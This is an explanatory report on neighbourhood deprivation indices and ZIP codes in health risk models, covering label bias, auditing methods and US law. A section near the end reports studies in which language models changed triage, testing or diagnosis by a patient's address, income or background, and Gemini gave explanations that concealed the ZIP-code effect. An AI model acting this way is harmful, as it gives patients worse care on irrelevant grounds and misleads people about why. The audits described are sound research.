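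Their main example comes from criminal justice, where courts want to know who will commit another crime but have data only on who gets arrested. If two men have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that man has probably committed fewer offences, because each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. If people tend to keep behaving as they have, he will probably commit fewer in future too, but police are more likely to arrest him for any he does commit. A model that uses his neighbourhood to predict arrest can therefore raise his score even though his risk of offending is lower than the other man's.

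The paper's supplement gives formulas for this example, with every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose neighbourhood and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, past and future behaviour have a covariance of 0.4, and neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Among people with the same past arrests, heavy policing then has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future offending.

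The opposite signs are the basis of the criterion. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, Z the feature in question and X all the other inputs. A developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X,

Cov(Y, Z) and Cov(Y′, Z) have opposite signs, or Cov(Y, Z) = 0.

Under this condition, the model without Z has a smaller mean squared error on the true outcome, even though the model with Z predicts the label better. The proof assumes that a given change in Z moves the prediction by the same amount for everyone.

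A feature can also worsen predictions when it moves the label and the true outcome in the same direction. If one unit of Z changes the label by c and the true outcome by b, the paper's theorem implies that adding Z changes the mean squared error by c(c − 2b) times the variance of Z. Adding Z therefore helps only if b has the same sign as c and is more than half as large. For example, a feature that raises spending by 10 points and need by 4 would worsen predictions of need.

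Extra inputs help when the label differs from the true outcome only by random error unrelated to the inputs, such as typing mistakes in bills that clerks make equally often for all patients. Problems arise when the errors follow a pattern, as they do when patients in some places get less care.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets. The first covered 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Nobody could observe who had actually offended again, so the team simulated offending under a range of assumptions. Adding the arrest location made predictions worse if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others with the same age and record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely. The team could not tell from the data which assumption was true.

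The second test used the dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which is synthetic to protect patients' privacy. The team trained two models to predict cost. One used 128 measures of current health, and the other added 22 inputs covering age, sex, race and past spending. The team counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it selected more Black patients. This is good evidence that extra inputs can do harm in health care, but the team removed all 22 together, so the test does not show which ones were responsible, and none of them described a neighbourhood.

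### Area deprivation, illness and spending

Area deprivation is a plausible variable to exclude from a prediction model because it can be associated with more illness but less spending. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same age and diagnoses, 400 of whom live in deprived areas. The hospital wants to find those who will become seriously ill next year, but it trains its model to predict who will have high bills.

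| | Deprived areas | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 600 |
| Become seriously ill | 30% | 20% |
| Run up high bills | 15% | 25% |
| Prediction without area | 21% | 21% |
| Prediction with area | 15% | 25% |

With the area as an input, the model predicts high bills perfectly in both groups, but it underestimates serious illness by 15 points in deprived areas and overestimates it by 5 points elsewhere. Without the area, these errors shrink to 9 points and 1 point, so the illness estimates are more accurate in both groups.

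If the hospital fills 100 places in a care programme by score, the model with the area gives every place to patients from better-off areas, 20 of whom would have become seriously ill. The model without it can't distinguish between these patients, so the hospital would in effect choose at random and reach 24 patients who would have become seriously ill. A model trained on illness itself, with the area included, would give every place to patients from deprived areas and reach 30. Adding the ZIP code therefore makes the selection worse under the first label and better when the label is illness.

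If only the rates of high bills change, to 24% of patients in deprived areas and 20% elsewhere, spending and illness both rise with deprivation. By the rule above, including the area then helps, because the 10-point difference in illness is more than half the 4-point difference in bills. The model still understates the gap in illness, but it ranks the groups correctly.

Real data suggest that living in a deprived area can raise or lower a person's score, depending on the kind of care the model predicts. The Medicaid enrollees whom Knox and colleagues studied made more emergency visits if they lived in the most deprived areas, but fewer mental health visits. Their address would therefore raise their scores in a model that predicts emergency visits and lower them in one that predicts mental health visits. Total cost includes both kinds of care, so a developer can't assume which way address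 will shift predicted cost.

The developer can easily check the label's half of the criterion, because it has the label and the area for every patient. The other half requires the true outcome, which Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting for a smaller group if collecting it for everyone costs too much. A hospital could examine several hundred patients from deprived and other areas who have similar records, and see which group is sicker. If it can't, it can try a range of assumptions about the true outcome and see whether its decision changes.

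### The Chicago discharge model

The University of Chicago's hospital system nearly used ZIP codes in a way that would have disadvantaged patients who needed help. In late 2017, its data scientists began building a model to predict how long patients would stay, according to *A fairer way forward for AI in health care* (Nordling, 2019). The hospital planned to assign case managers to the patients most likely to leave early, who would prevent delays by handling practical matters such as arranging care at home.

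The team started with clinical data from the previous three years. When it added other information, ZIP code was one of the best predictors. Patients from poor and mainly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay in hospital longer, so the more accurate model would have sent case managers to patients who were on average richer and whiter. Marshall Chin, a physician and one of Rajkomar's co-authors, says in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal* that the data team was "horrified" by this. The team then worked with the hospital's diversity and equity committee on a checklist for building and using models.

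Length of stay was a much less problematic label than cost, since it is easy to record and the model predicted it well. The harm came from pairing the prediction with the wrong action. Nordling reports that the team did not know why the stays differed. Patients from poorer areas might have arrived sicker or received worse treatment. The reason matters because a case manager can shorten delays but can't cure an illness.

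To illustrate what was at stake for the hospital's own goal, suppose 400 of 1,000 patients come from deprived areas and lose two days each to practical delays, while the other 600 lose half a day each. Suppose also that a case manager halves a patient's delay, and that the hospital has enough staff to provide one for 100 patients.

| Who gets a case manager | Days saved |
|---|---|
| 100 patients from better-off areas | 25 |
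| 40 from deprived areas and 60 from others | 55 |
| 100 patients from deprived areas | 100 |

The middle row is what Rajkomar and colleagues call equal allocation, which gives each group its proportionate share of a resource, adjusted if necessary for differences in illness. Chin suggests achieving this by changing the model's thresholds. Equal allocation is easy to apply and avoids the worst outcome. But if the delays really are longer in deprived areas, the hospital would do better to predict avoidable delay and send case managers where it is longest. Using ZIP code in the prediction would then help poorer patients.

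HealthITAnalytics' *Using Social Determinants of Health Data in Machine Learning Reduced Bias* describes work at Northwestern Medicine on five models that predict the outcomes of hospitalised patients. Without social data, the best model missed too many cases among female, Black and poorer patients. Adding 15 social measures, including the SDI and the ADI, made the models fairer. The report does not separate the two indices' effect from that of the other measures.

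### Missed appointments

Clinics also use models to predict which patients will miss an appointment, and deprivation is a useful predictor. Ellis, McQueenie and colleagues (2017), in *Demographic and practice factors predicting repeated non-attendance in primary care*, found that Scottish patients from the most deprived areas were more likely to miss several appointments with their family doctor.

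A clinic can respond to a high score by booking a second patient into the same slot. If each patient has a 30% chance of missing the appointment, double-booking reduces the chance that the doctor is idle from 30% to 9%, but there is a 49% chance that both patients turn up and one has to wait.

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (*Overbooked and Overlooked*, 2022) studied this practice at a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than others. Scheduling by predicted risk put Black patients in overbooked slots more often, so they waited longer. The team warns that long waits may discourage patients from coming back, which would raise their future scores. The team then changed the scheduling method to also minimise the racial gap in waiting times. This removed the gap without significantly increasing the clinic's costs, while still using the predictions.

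Murray, Wachter and Cucina (2020), in *Discrimination By Artificial Intelligence In A Commercial Electronic Health Record*, raised a similar concern about a missed-appointment model from Epic, the medical records company. Its possible inputs included ethnicity, religion and how a patient pays for care. They argue that clinics should respond to a high score by offering help, such as reminders or more convenient times, instead of overbooking. Removing the sensitive inputs would not fix the problem, because a record of past missed appointments can reflect the same hardships.

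Offering help does not always work. Chaiyachati, Hubbard and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Rideshare-Based Transportation Services and Missed Primary Care Appointments*, offered free rides to Medicaid patients in West Philadelphia. Few accepted, and patients offered rides missed 36.5% of their appointments, compared with 36.7% for patients who were not. The trial offered rides whether or not patients had trouble travelling, so rides could still help those who do.

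There is better evidence for phone calls. *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test in an American health system that serves many poor patients. Staff called some of the patients with a high predicted risk of missing their appointments, as well as sending the usual automatic reminders. The calls reduced missed appointments, and the benefit was larger for Black patients.

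Missed appointments are a poor training label for a score used to decide who needs a ride. The record is the same whether a patient had no bus fare, could not leave work or forgot, and a deprivation index doesn't show which reason applied. A clinic offering transport would do better to use the score to decide whom to call, and then ask those patients whether they need a ride.

### Who bears the errors

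In the made-up town from the introduction, the index gave 14,000 patients scores that were too high (false positives) and 8,000 patients scores that were too low (false negatives).

If a clinic in that town offered free transport to everyone in the deprived tracts, 14,000 people would get an offer they did not need, which would do them no harm, and 8,000 poor people would get no offer. If an insurer used the same scores to raise premiums, the 14,000 would overpay and the 8,000 would escape the increase. The 6,000 poor residents of the deprived tracts, whom the index classified correctly, would also pay more. A more accurate score would spare the 14,000 but not the 6,000, because raising premiums for people with high scores harms even those who are scored correctly.

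When the main danger is that a model misses patients who are about to deteriorate, Rajkomar and colleagues recommend making sure it finds the same share of them in every group. When a false alarm leads to something harmful, such as an unnecessary biopsy, they recommend making sure it correctly rules out the same share of healthy patients in every group.

The table applies this reasoning to five actions that might follow a high score.

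| Action after a high score | Who bears a false positive | Who bears a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Offer help, such as a call or a ride | The clinic, which spends a little on someone who does not need it | The patient, who gets no offer |
| Ration help, such as places in a care programme | A sicker patient, who loses the place | The patient, who loses the place to someone healthier |
| Overbook the appointment | The patient, who turns up and has to wait | The clinic, which has an empty slot, and others waiting for an appointment |
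| Raise the price of insurance | The patient, who overpays | The insurer, which may pass the loss on to other customers |
| Deny cover or treatment | The patient, who goes without | The insurer or hospital, which pays for more care than it expected |

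## Auditing a finished tool

A hospital that buys a risk tool often can't see its code, but it can run the tool on patients it chooses and compare past scores with what later happened to those patients. These checks show which errors the tool makes and which patients they affect.

### Changing only the address

In the simplest check, the auditor runs a patient's record through the tool, changes only the address to one in a much richer or poorer area, and runs it again. Any difference in the score must come from the address. This check requires no data on who became ill.

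Testing one record can show that the address matters, but not how often it changes a decision. To measure that, the auditor can take a random sample of real records and score each patient twice, first with an address in the least deprived area the clinic serves and then with one in the most deprived. The auditor can then report the share of patients who cross the treatment threshold between the two scores. If 5% of 400 patients do, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

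The auditor should also leave the address blank, because tools such as PREVENT and QRISK differ in how they handle a missing address. Entering two addresses on opposite sides of a street that divides two census tracts shows how much a score depends on where the boundary falls.

Swapping a patient's address for one in a poorer neighbourhood doesn't show whether a difference in score is justified, since people there may really be at higher risk. An unchanged score doesn't show that the tool is fair either, because other inputs that vary by neighbourhood, such as insurance type or past missed appointments, stay the same in the swap. Commercial scores are harder to test this way, because the vendor may have no record of the patient at the new address.

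### Calibration in each group

An auditor needs to know who became ill to find out whether a difference in scores is justified. Suppose a tool predicts heart disease for 8,000 patients in well-off areas and 8,000 in deprived areas. It gives both groups the same spread of scores, with a mean of 10%. Heart disease then develops in 10% of the patients in well-off areas and 15% of those in deprived areas.

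| Score | Patients in each group | Fall ill, well-off areas | Fall ill, deprived areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4,000 | 160 (4%) | 240 (6%) |
| 8% | 2,000 | 160 (8%) | 240 (12%) |
| 24% | 2,000 | 480 (24%) | 720 (36%) |
| All | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 1,200 (15%) |

Doctors offer a drug at a predicted risk of 10% or more, so in each group only the 2,000 patients with a score of 24% get it. The 2,000 patients in deprived areas who score 8% have a real risk of 12%, so they miss out on a drug they should qualify for.

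An overall check would show 2,000 cases where the tool predicted 1,600. If the hospital responded by raising every score by a quarter, the patients in well-off areas who scored 8% would reach the threshold too, although their original scores were correct.

Checking each group separately avoids this mistake, but small groups give unreliable results. With 100 patients from deprived areas, the tool would predict 10 cases and about 15 would occur, which could be chance. With 400 patients, it would predict 40 and about 60 would occur, which is very unlikely to be chance. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* reports 100 simulated tests of a COVID-19 model, each on 100 patients. The calibration curves scattered widely even though the simulation assumed that the model was exactly right.

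For the same COVID-19 model, *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives a minimum of 423 patients to measure the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about 0.11. About 43% of those patients deteriorated. In a group where only 10% fall ill, the same precision requires about 2,900 patients.

A calibration check depends on an accurate record of who fell ill. If doctors in poor areas miss diagnoses, an accurate tool will appear to overestimate risk there. A tool trained on the wrong label can also pass a calibration check against that label, as the cost-based care-management model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have.

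### Audits of PREVENT

Results for PREVENT differ between health systems, so a hospital can't rely on another hospital's audit. According to the American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk in Diverse Populations?* (2025), the equations came close to the observed rate of heart attack and stroke at Penn but underestimated it at Mass General Brigham, Mount Sinai and Vanderbilt. The error was larger among women at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt, and among men at Mount Sinai. By contrast, *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, which covers more than 361,000 patients, found good calibration in most of the Asian and Hispanic subgroups it examined.

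Hong and colleagues tested whether retraining on local patients would help at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. They compared the published equations with models fitted to Duke's own records, including a neural network, and with a recalibrated version of PREVENT. The study used 406,230 patients, of whom 127,151 had complete data. Retraining hardly changed how well the models ranked patients and only modestly improved calibration. A hospital like Duke would gain little from building a new model, and adjusting its existing scores would be much cheaper.

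Missing data made the underestimation worse. The team replaced each missing value with the median for patients of the same race and sex, so race could affect a patient's score even though the equations leave it out. An auditor should ask how a tool handles missing values, especially if patients in poor areas have fewer test results on file.

The published summary's claim of consistent performance across subgroups holds better for ranking than for calibration. AJMC's news report *PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data* (2026) quotes the team as finding "calibration disparities in disadvantaged populations". The team advises health systems to check calibration in each subgroup before using the equations, particularly where a fixed threshold decides treatment. Follow-up lasted at most eight years, and the records could miss heart attacks treated outside Duke's network.

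### Missed cases and false alarms

In the invented example, the hospital could fix calibration by multiplying the scores of patients in deprived areas by 1.5. The table shows which patients it would then offer the drug.

| | Well-off areas | Deprived areas, before the fix | Deprived areas, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients offered the drug | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of future cases offered it | 480 of 800 (60%) | 720 of 1,200 (60%) | 960 of 1,200 (80%) |
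| Share of those who stay well offered it | 1,520 of 7,200 (21%) | 1,280 of 6,800 (19%) | 3,040 of 6,800 (45%) |

Before the fix, the tool missed 40% of future cases in both groups, so it would have passed an audit that compared only missed cases. After the fix, its risk predictions are accurate in both groups, but it misses 40% of cases in well-off areas and 20% in deprived ones. It also offers the drug to far more people in deprived areas who would have stayed well. These differences arise because half the patients in deprived areas have a true risk above 10%, compared with a quarter of those in well-off areas.

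The hospital could make the error rates roughly equal again by raising the threshold to 15% in deprived areas. But it would then refuse the drug to a patient there with a 12% risk who would qualify for it elsewhere. When prescribing a drug, accurate risk estimates matter more than equal error rates, because the doctor is weighing benefit and harm for one person.

Comparing missed cases takes a larger sample than most audits have, because only patients who fall ill count. An auditor needs about 80 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 80%. Detecting a difference between 60% and 65% takes about 1,500 cases per group, or 15,000 patients per group if 10% fall ill.

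*KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a gap of five percentage points takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. Its simulation detected the gap only 73% of the time at that size. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark was that large. Half had about 300 patients or fewer, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. Finding no significant difference in groups this small is weak evidence that the tool works equally well for them. Even the 14-point gap in the Cincinnati address model would be hard to confirm with so few patients.

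### The UC Davis care-management model

UC Davis Health in California ran both kinds of check on a model that estimates a patient's chance of an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. Care managers review patients who score 60 or more and decide with each patient's doctor whether to offer help. The hospital based that cut-off on how many patients its staff could contact.

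Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, describe the audit as part of a nine-step process that also includes asking patients how they feel about the use of such a model, reviewing the hospital's history with local communities, and training outreach staff. The team compared the scores of 114,311 patients with what happened to them, by race and by quarter of the Healthy Places Index, a California measure on which a higher score means healthier living conditions. The table gives the results for unplanned hospital stays.

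| | Least healthy quarter of areas | Healthiest quarter of areas |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had a stay | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| Share of them the model flagged | 46% | 27% |
| Number it missed | about 1,070 | about 620 |
| Flagged patients who had a stay | 26% | 18% |
| AUC | 0.769 | 0.765 |

In the least healthy areas, the model missed a smaller share of cases but missed more people overall. Patients there were more likely to be hospitalised than patients in the healthiest areas with the same score. Gupta and colleagues call this underprediction, but the model overestimated risk for everyone, because the team had trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without a hospital stay or emergency visit. It overestimated risk less for people in the least healthy areas and for Black and Hispanic patients, so a care programme that ranks patients by score would place them below others with the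 same actual risk.

UC Davis Health says in a news release that the team found the "ideal threshold percentile" to reduce the underprediction. According to the paper, the hospital kept its existing cut-off of 60. A different cut-off would change how many patients staff contact but would not correct anyone's score.

Gupta and colleagues also conclude that the process improved fairness, but the paper can't show an improvement because it gives only one set of accuracy figures, with no earlier set for comparison. The audit shows that a hospital can run these tests itself, and the team says a part-time statistician is enough, even for a model bought from a vendor. But the team dropped 21.6% of patients because of missing data. Some had no index value because the hospital had no address for them, and these patients may include homeless people.

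### Comparing neighbours

A tool can rank a clinic's patients well by separating rich areas from poor ones, yet be unable to tell which of two neighbours is at higher risk. To check, the auditor calculates the AUC using only patients from the same area. In the made-up town from the introduction, a score based only on a person's tract has an AUC of 0.57 for diabetes across the town and exactly 0.5 within any tract.

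Measuring an AUC of about 0.77 to within 0.05 takes roughly 940 patients if 10% fall ill, and few clinics have that many in one tract. The auditor can instead compare the risk score of each patient who fell ill with the scores of patients from the same tract who did not, then combine the results for all tracts. A low AUC from this test doesn't always mean the tool is poor, because neighbours of similar age and health are hard to tell apart. Running the same test on age alone shows whether the tool predicts illness better than age does.

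At UC Davis, the model's AUC for hospital stays was between 0.76 and 0.78 in every quartile of the Healthy Places Index, so it does more than separate healthy areas from unhealthy ones. But each quartile contains many neighbourhoods, so this is a weaker test than a comparison within tracts.

### Comparing people with the same income

A tool can also be well calibrated in every area but wrong about most of the people who live there. In the made-up town's deprived tracts, the tract-only heart disease model predicted 1,560 cases, and 1,560 occurred. The errors appear when the auditor also divides residents by their own income. Among poor residents of those tracts, the model predicted 468 cases, but 720 occurred.

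The auditor can then compare people with the same income in different areas. Among residents who are not poor, 6% fall ill in the deprived tracts and 5% elsewhere, less than half the gap the model predicted from the address.

Small clinics can detect only the largest of these errors. A clinic with 10,000 patients typical of the town would have 800 poor patients outside the deprived tracts. The tool would predict about 45 cases among them, and 88 would occur, a gap too big to be chance. But distinguishing a 6% risk from a 5% risk takes about 8,100 patients from each kind of area, and the clinic has only 1,400 non-poor patients in the deprived tracts.

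Few medical records include patients' income. Medicaid status is a rough substitute, or the clinic can survey a sample that includes extra poor patients from well-off areas. Even with good income data, the test can't show whether any remaining difference comes from the place itself.

### Which groups to check

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI. Of these, 90% divided patients by demographic traits, mostly sex, race and age. Only 19% used a socioeconomic measure, such as insurance, income or education, and the review does not list neighbourhood deprivation among the measures used.

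The team also interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools being considered at Stanford Health Care, asking among other things whether any group was more likely to be harmed. One tool predicts which laboratory tests are unnecessary, another looks for a rare heart condition, and the third predicts readmission within 30 days. From the interviews, the team identified 11 groups at risk, most of them defined by social circumstances or illness.

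Interviews are an inexpensive way to find groups that a standard list would miss, but showing that a tool fails those groups requires outcome data. An auditor should also choose the groups before looking at the results, because someone who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to look like a problem by chance.

### Chatbots and language models

Hospitals and patients also ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for advice on symptoms and referrals, and an auditor can use the address swap on these too. As *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains, if two case descriptions differ in one detail and get different diagnoses, that detail caused the difference, but the test can't show why. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor has to run each version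 many times. Telling a referral rate of 64% from one of 75% takes about 250 runs of each version.

Most audits change a description of the patient, such as their income or job. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, also tested the neighbourhood alone. In every version, the patient described a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure in the skull. Some versions added a sentence about insurance, work or housing. Others added only a ZIP code, taken from one of six pairs that each matched a rich and a poor part of the same metropolitan area. Wong ran each ZIP code 150 times on Gemini and 80 times on the other two models, and recorded how often the models sent the patient to an emergency department.

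| Model | Referral rate across stated circumstances | Poor ZIP codes minus rich ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% to 73% | 11.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% to 100% | −0.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% to 100% | 2.0 points |

Only Gemini responded reliably to the ZIP code. It referred patients from the poorer area more often in all six pairs, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in only two. Gemini never mentioned money, access to care or location in 2,100 answers to prompts with a ZIP code, so its explanations would not have revealed the pattern.

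Wong suggests that Gemini assumes poorer patients can't easily see a doctor later. That might make sense for some patients, but these symptoms need urgent attention in anyone. Gemini sent patients from the rich ZIP codes to an emergency department only 58% to 72% of the time. The test used one set of symptoms, and the ZIP codes may also differ in racial makeup and density, so it doesn't establish that income caused the gap. In a related paper, *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), a model used the language of the question as a clue to the patient's country and changed its advice to match.

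Changing a patient's address can alter the wording of a care plan without altering the treatment. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, asked seven chatbots to write a plan for a five-year-old boy with asthma. They changed only his name and his address, which was in either Palo Alto, a wealthy Californian city, or Indianola, a small town in Mississippi. For a boy called Liam, changing the address from Palo Alto to Indianola raised the frequency of words about cost and insurance from 2.0 to 4.7 per thousand, and the share of plans recommending a social worker or similar guide from 28% to 71%.

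Every plan still named a major specialist centre first. A family in rural Mississippi may well need more help with travel and insurance, so these differences could reflect good care. But 83% of the plans offered no practical help before they turned to treatment. The two places also differ in distance to specialists, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deprivation.

Audits that describe the patient's circumstances have reached different conclusions about who benefits. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income ones. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found that ten models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment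 for low-income, unemployed or homeless patients than for others with the same bowel complaints.

*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) found the opposite preference when a GPT-5 model had to choose which of two patients would get a scarce resource, such as a place with a complex-care team. The prompt stated that both had the same need and would benefit equally. Having a high-status job instead of hourly work lowered a patient's chance of selection by 19.5 percentage points, and being Black instead of white raised it by 16.3 points. The model also chose the first-listed patient 77% of the time, so an auditor who always listed the poorer patient first would have found a large bias that was partly due to the order.

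Telling a model to ignore irrelevant details helps only sometimes. In Wong's test, such an instruction halved Gemini's ZIP code gap overall but widened it for the San Francisco Bay Area pair. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, described the same seizure symptoms to six models, once in a male banker from Texas and once in an undocumented Mexican woman in dirty clothes. The models correctly diagnosed epilepsy in 58% of answers about the banker and 13% of those about the woman. An added instruction narrowed the gap from 45 points to 27.

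With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from diagnosing the woman correctly in 30% of its answers to never doing so, while it still diagnosed the banker correctly every time. Because the two patients also differed in sex and nationality, the study can't show how much of the gap came from poverty. A hospital that adds such an instruction needs to repeat the swap test with it in place, and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

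## What the law requires

No US federal rule bans the use of ZIP codes in health scores. The main federal law prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and a neighbourhood score can put a racial group at a disadvantage without using race. As of December 2026, hospitals are still legally required to manage that risk. But a rule requiring software vendors to disclose what goes into their tools is about to end, and the president has told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about race-neutral policies that burden one racial group more than others.

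### Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, applies to health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals, doctors who treat Medicaid patients, and insurers that receive federal subsidies. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a section on "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210) to its Section 1557 regulations. The section has three parts, set out in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

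- Covered organisations must not discriminate on any of the six grounds through their use of these tools.
- They must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that "measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability".
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

The first part took effect in July 2024 and the other two on 1 May 2025.

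The definition covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. HHS (Federal Register, 2024) lists flowcharts, formulas, calculators and the software insurers use to approve treatment in advance. PREVENT and commercial care-management models therefore count. Tools for billing, staffing or scheduling do not, unless they affect clinical decisions. The section probably does not cover a clinic that overbooks patients from poor ZIP codes, but the general ban on discrimination in health programmes does. HHS asked for comments on whether to extend the section to scheduling tools, citing research that such tools can lead to rushed care for poorer patients.

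### Whether the rule reaches ZIP codes

The regulation does not mention ZIP codes. Some commenters on the draft worried about inputs that stand in for race, and HHS replied that Section 1557 already prohibits discrimination by proxy. But it did not require hospitals to find every tool that uses an indirect measure of race or disability, because there are so many such measures. It told them only to "exercise caution" with tools known to use them.

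A hospital therefore doesn't have to search its software for ZIP codes, but it breaks the law if a ZIP code leads it to discriminate by race. Most clinical tools also use age or sex, however, and the hospital does have to identify those tools. PREVENT, for example, uses both. For each tool identified, the third part of the regulation covers any discrimination "resulting from the tool's use", not just discrimination caused by age or sex. On that wording, the hospital should consider the effect of the ZIP code too. HHS has not spelled out this reading, and it says an input such as age may need little more than a clinical justification.

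Some indices are harder to classify. The SVI's count of minority residents measures the race of a patient's neighbours, not the patient's own. A cautious hospital would treat it as covered by the law.

What counts as reasonable depends on the organisation. HHS said it may consider the organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it about possible discrimination, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. HHS declined to require any particular remedy, but gave the example of a hospital replacing the race-adjusted kidney equation with the newer one. It also declined to exempt tools meant to reduce health disparities, but said hospitals may use them if the tools do not discriminate. Using a deprivation index to offer extra help is therefore lawful in principle.

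Patients will find the rule hard to use. HHS did not require hospitals to tell them about the tools, so few will know they have anything to complain about. A patient can ask for her medical record, but it will show the score only if someone recorded it there. Poverty is not one of the six protected grounds, so a tool that works badly for poor people of every race breaks the rule only if it also disadvantages a protected group.

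In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the 2024 regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. Section 92.210 was not among them, and according to HHS's notice in the Federal Register (2026), the provisions that were not struck down remain in force. The text of 92.210 was unchanged in July 2026.

### Disclosure by software vendors

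A hospital can manage a proxy only if it knows that a tool uses one, and HHS expected a second rule, HTI-1, to supply that information. Since January 2025, the rule has required vendors of federally certified record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data and how well it performs. Vendors must also disclose whether the tool uses race, ethnicity, language or data on social determinants of health.

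HTI-1 defines the social data using the government's standard list of items in a patient's record, most of which concern the patient's own circumstances. A vendor could therefore argue that an index looked up from an address does not count. The rule also sets no performance standard, so a vendor whose tool worked badly in poor areas could comply by reporting its results.

ONC, the office that certifies the software, proposed to repeal these requirements in December 2025. Its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, says the proposal would "fully remove" the AI "model card", the common name for such a disclosure. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC argued that the disclosures had no demonstrated clinical usefulness and did not fit the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC had proposed to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria but cut only 14.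 It still repealed the model card requirements, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

The final rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a letter to Congress from the Government Accountability Office. The disclosure duty is therefore still in force in early December but will end within weeks.

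The repeal doesn't change Section 1557, but it will make it easier for hospitals to meet their duty without finding a problem. One of HHS's tests is whether the developer told the hospital about possible discrimination, and developers will soon have less reason to do so. A hospital that has grounds to suspect a problem should still consult public sources or ask the developer. The repeal also doesn't prevent it from requiring disclosure in the contract.

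### Disparate impact

American law distinguishes between treating people differently because of their race and using a neutral rule that burdens one racial group more, which is called disparate impact. Under the usual test for disparate impact, a complainant must first show that the rule harms one group disproportionately. The organisation must then show a substantial, legitimate reason for the rule. The complainant can still win by showing that a less harmful rule would serve the same purpose.

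Most objections to ZIP codes concern effect rather than intent. It would have been hard to show that the Chicago team behind the discharge model meant to disadvantage Black patients, but someone could have shown that the model had this effect and that a different label would have served the hospital better.

Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, so enforcement depends on federal agencies. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in December 2025 the Justice Department deleted them from its own Title VI regulations.

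That deletion covers organisations funded by the Justice Department. HHS has separate Title VI regulations, in 45 CFR part 80, which have long prohibited methods with a discriminatory effect. Section 1557's regulation refers to part 80 instead of repeating it, so any change to part 80 carries over to section 1557. A hospital's lawyers need to check the current wording of part 80 as well as 92.210.

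Whatever part 80 says, a hospital may not choose a ZIP code because it tracks race. If a hospital keeps a tool after an audit shows that it harms Black patients, a complainant could use that as evidence of intent, though it is not proof. This gives hospitals a reason not to audit, but a hospital that never checks will struggle to show reasonable efforts under 92.210. State law may be stricter. California, for example, has its own disparate-impact rules for state-funded programmes.

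### Screening for social needs

Federal policy has also reduced the incentive to ask patients about their circumstances, the main alternative to using neighbourhood data. From 2024, CMS required hospitals to report how many adult inpatients they screened for problems with food, housing, transport, utility bills and personal safety, and how many had each problem. CMS dropped both measures in its hospital payment rule for the 2026 fiscal year. In January 2026 it abolished a small separate fee that Medicare paid doctors for assessing a patient's social risks.

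Hospitals may still ask these questions. But they now bear more of the cost themselves, while the SDI remains free.
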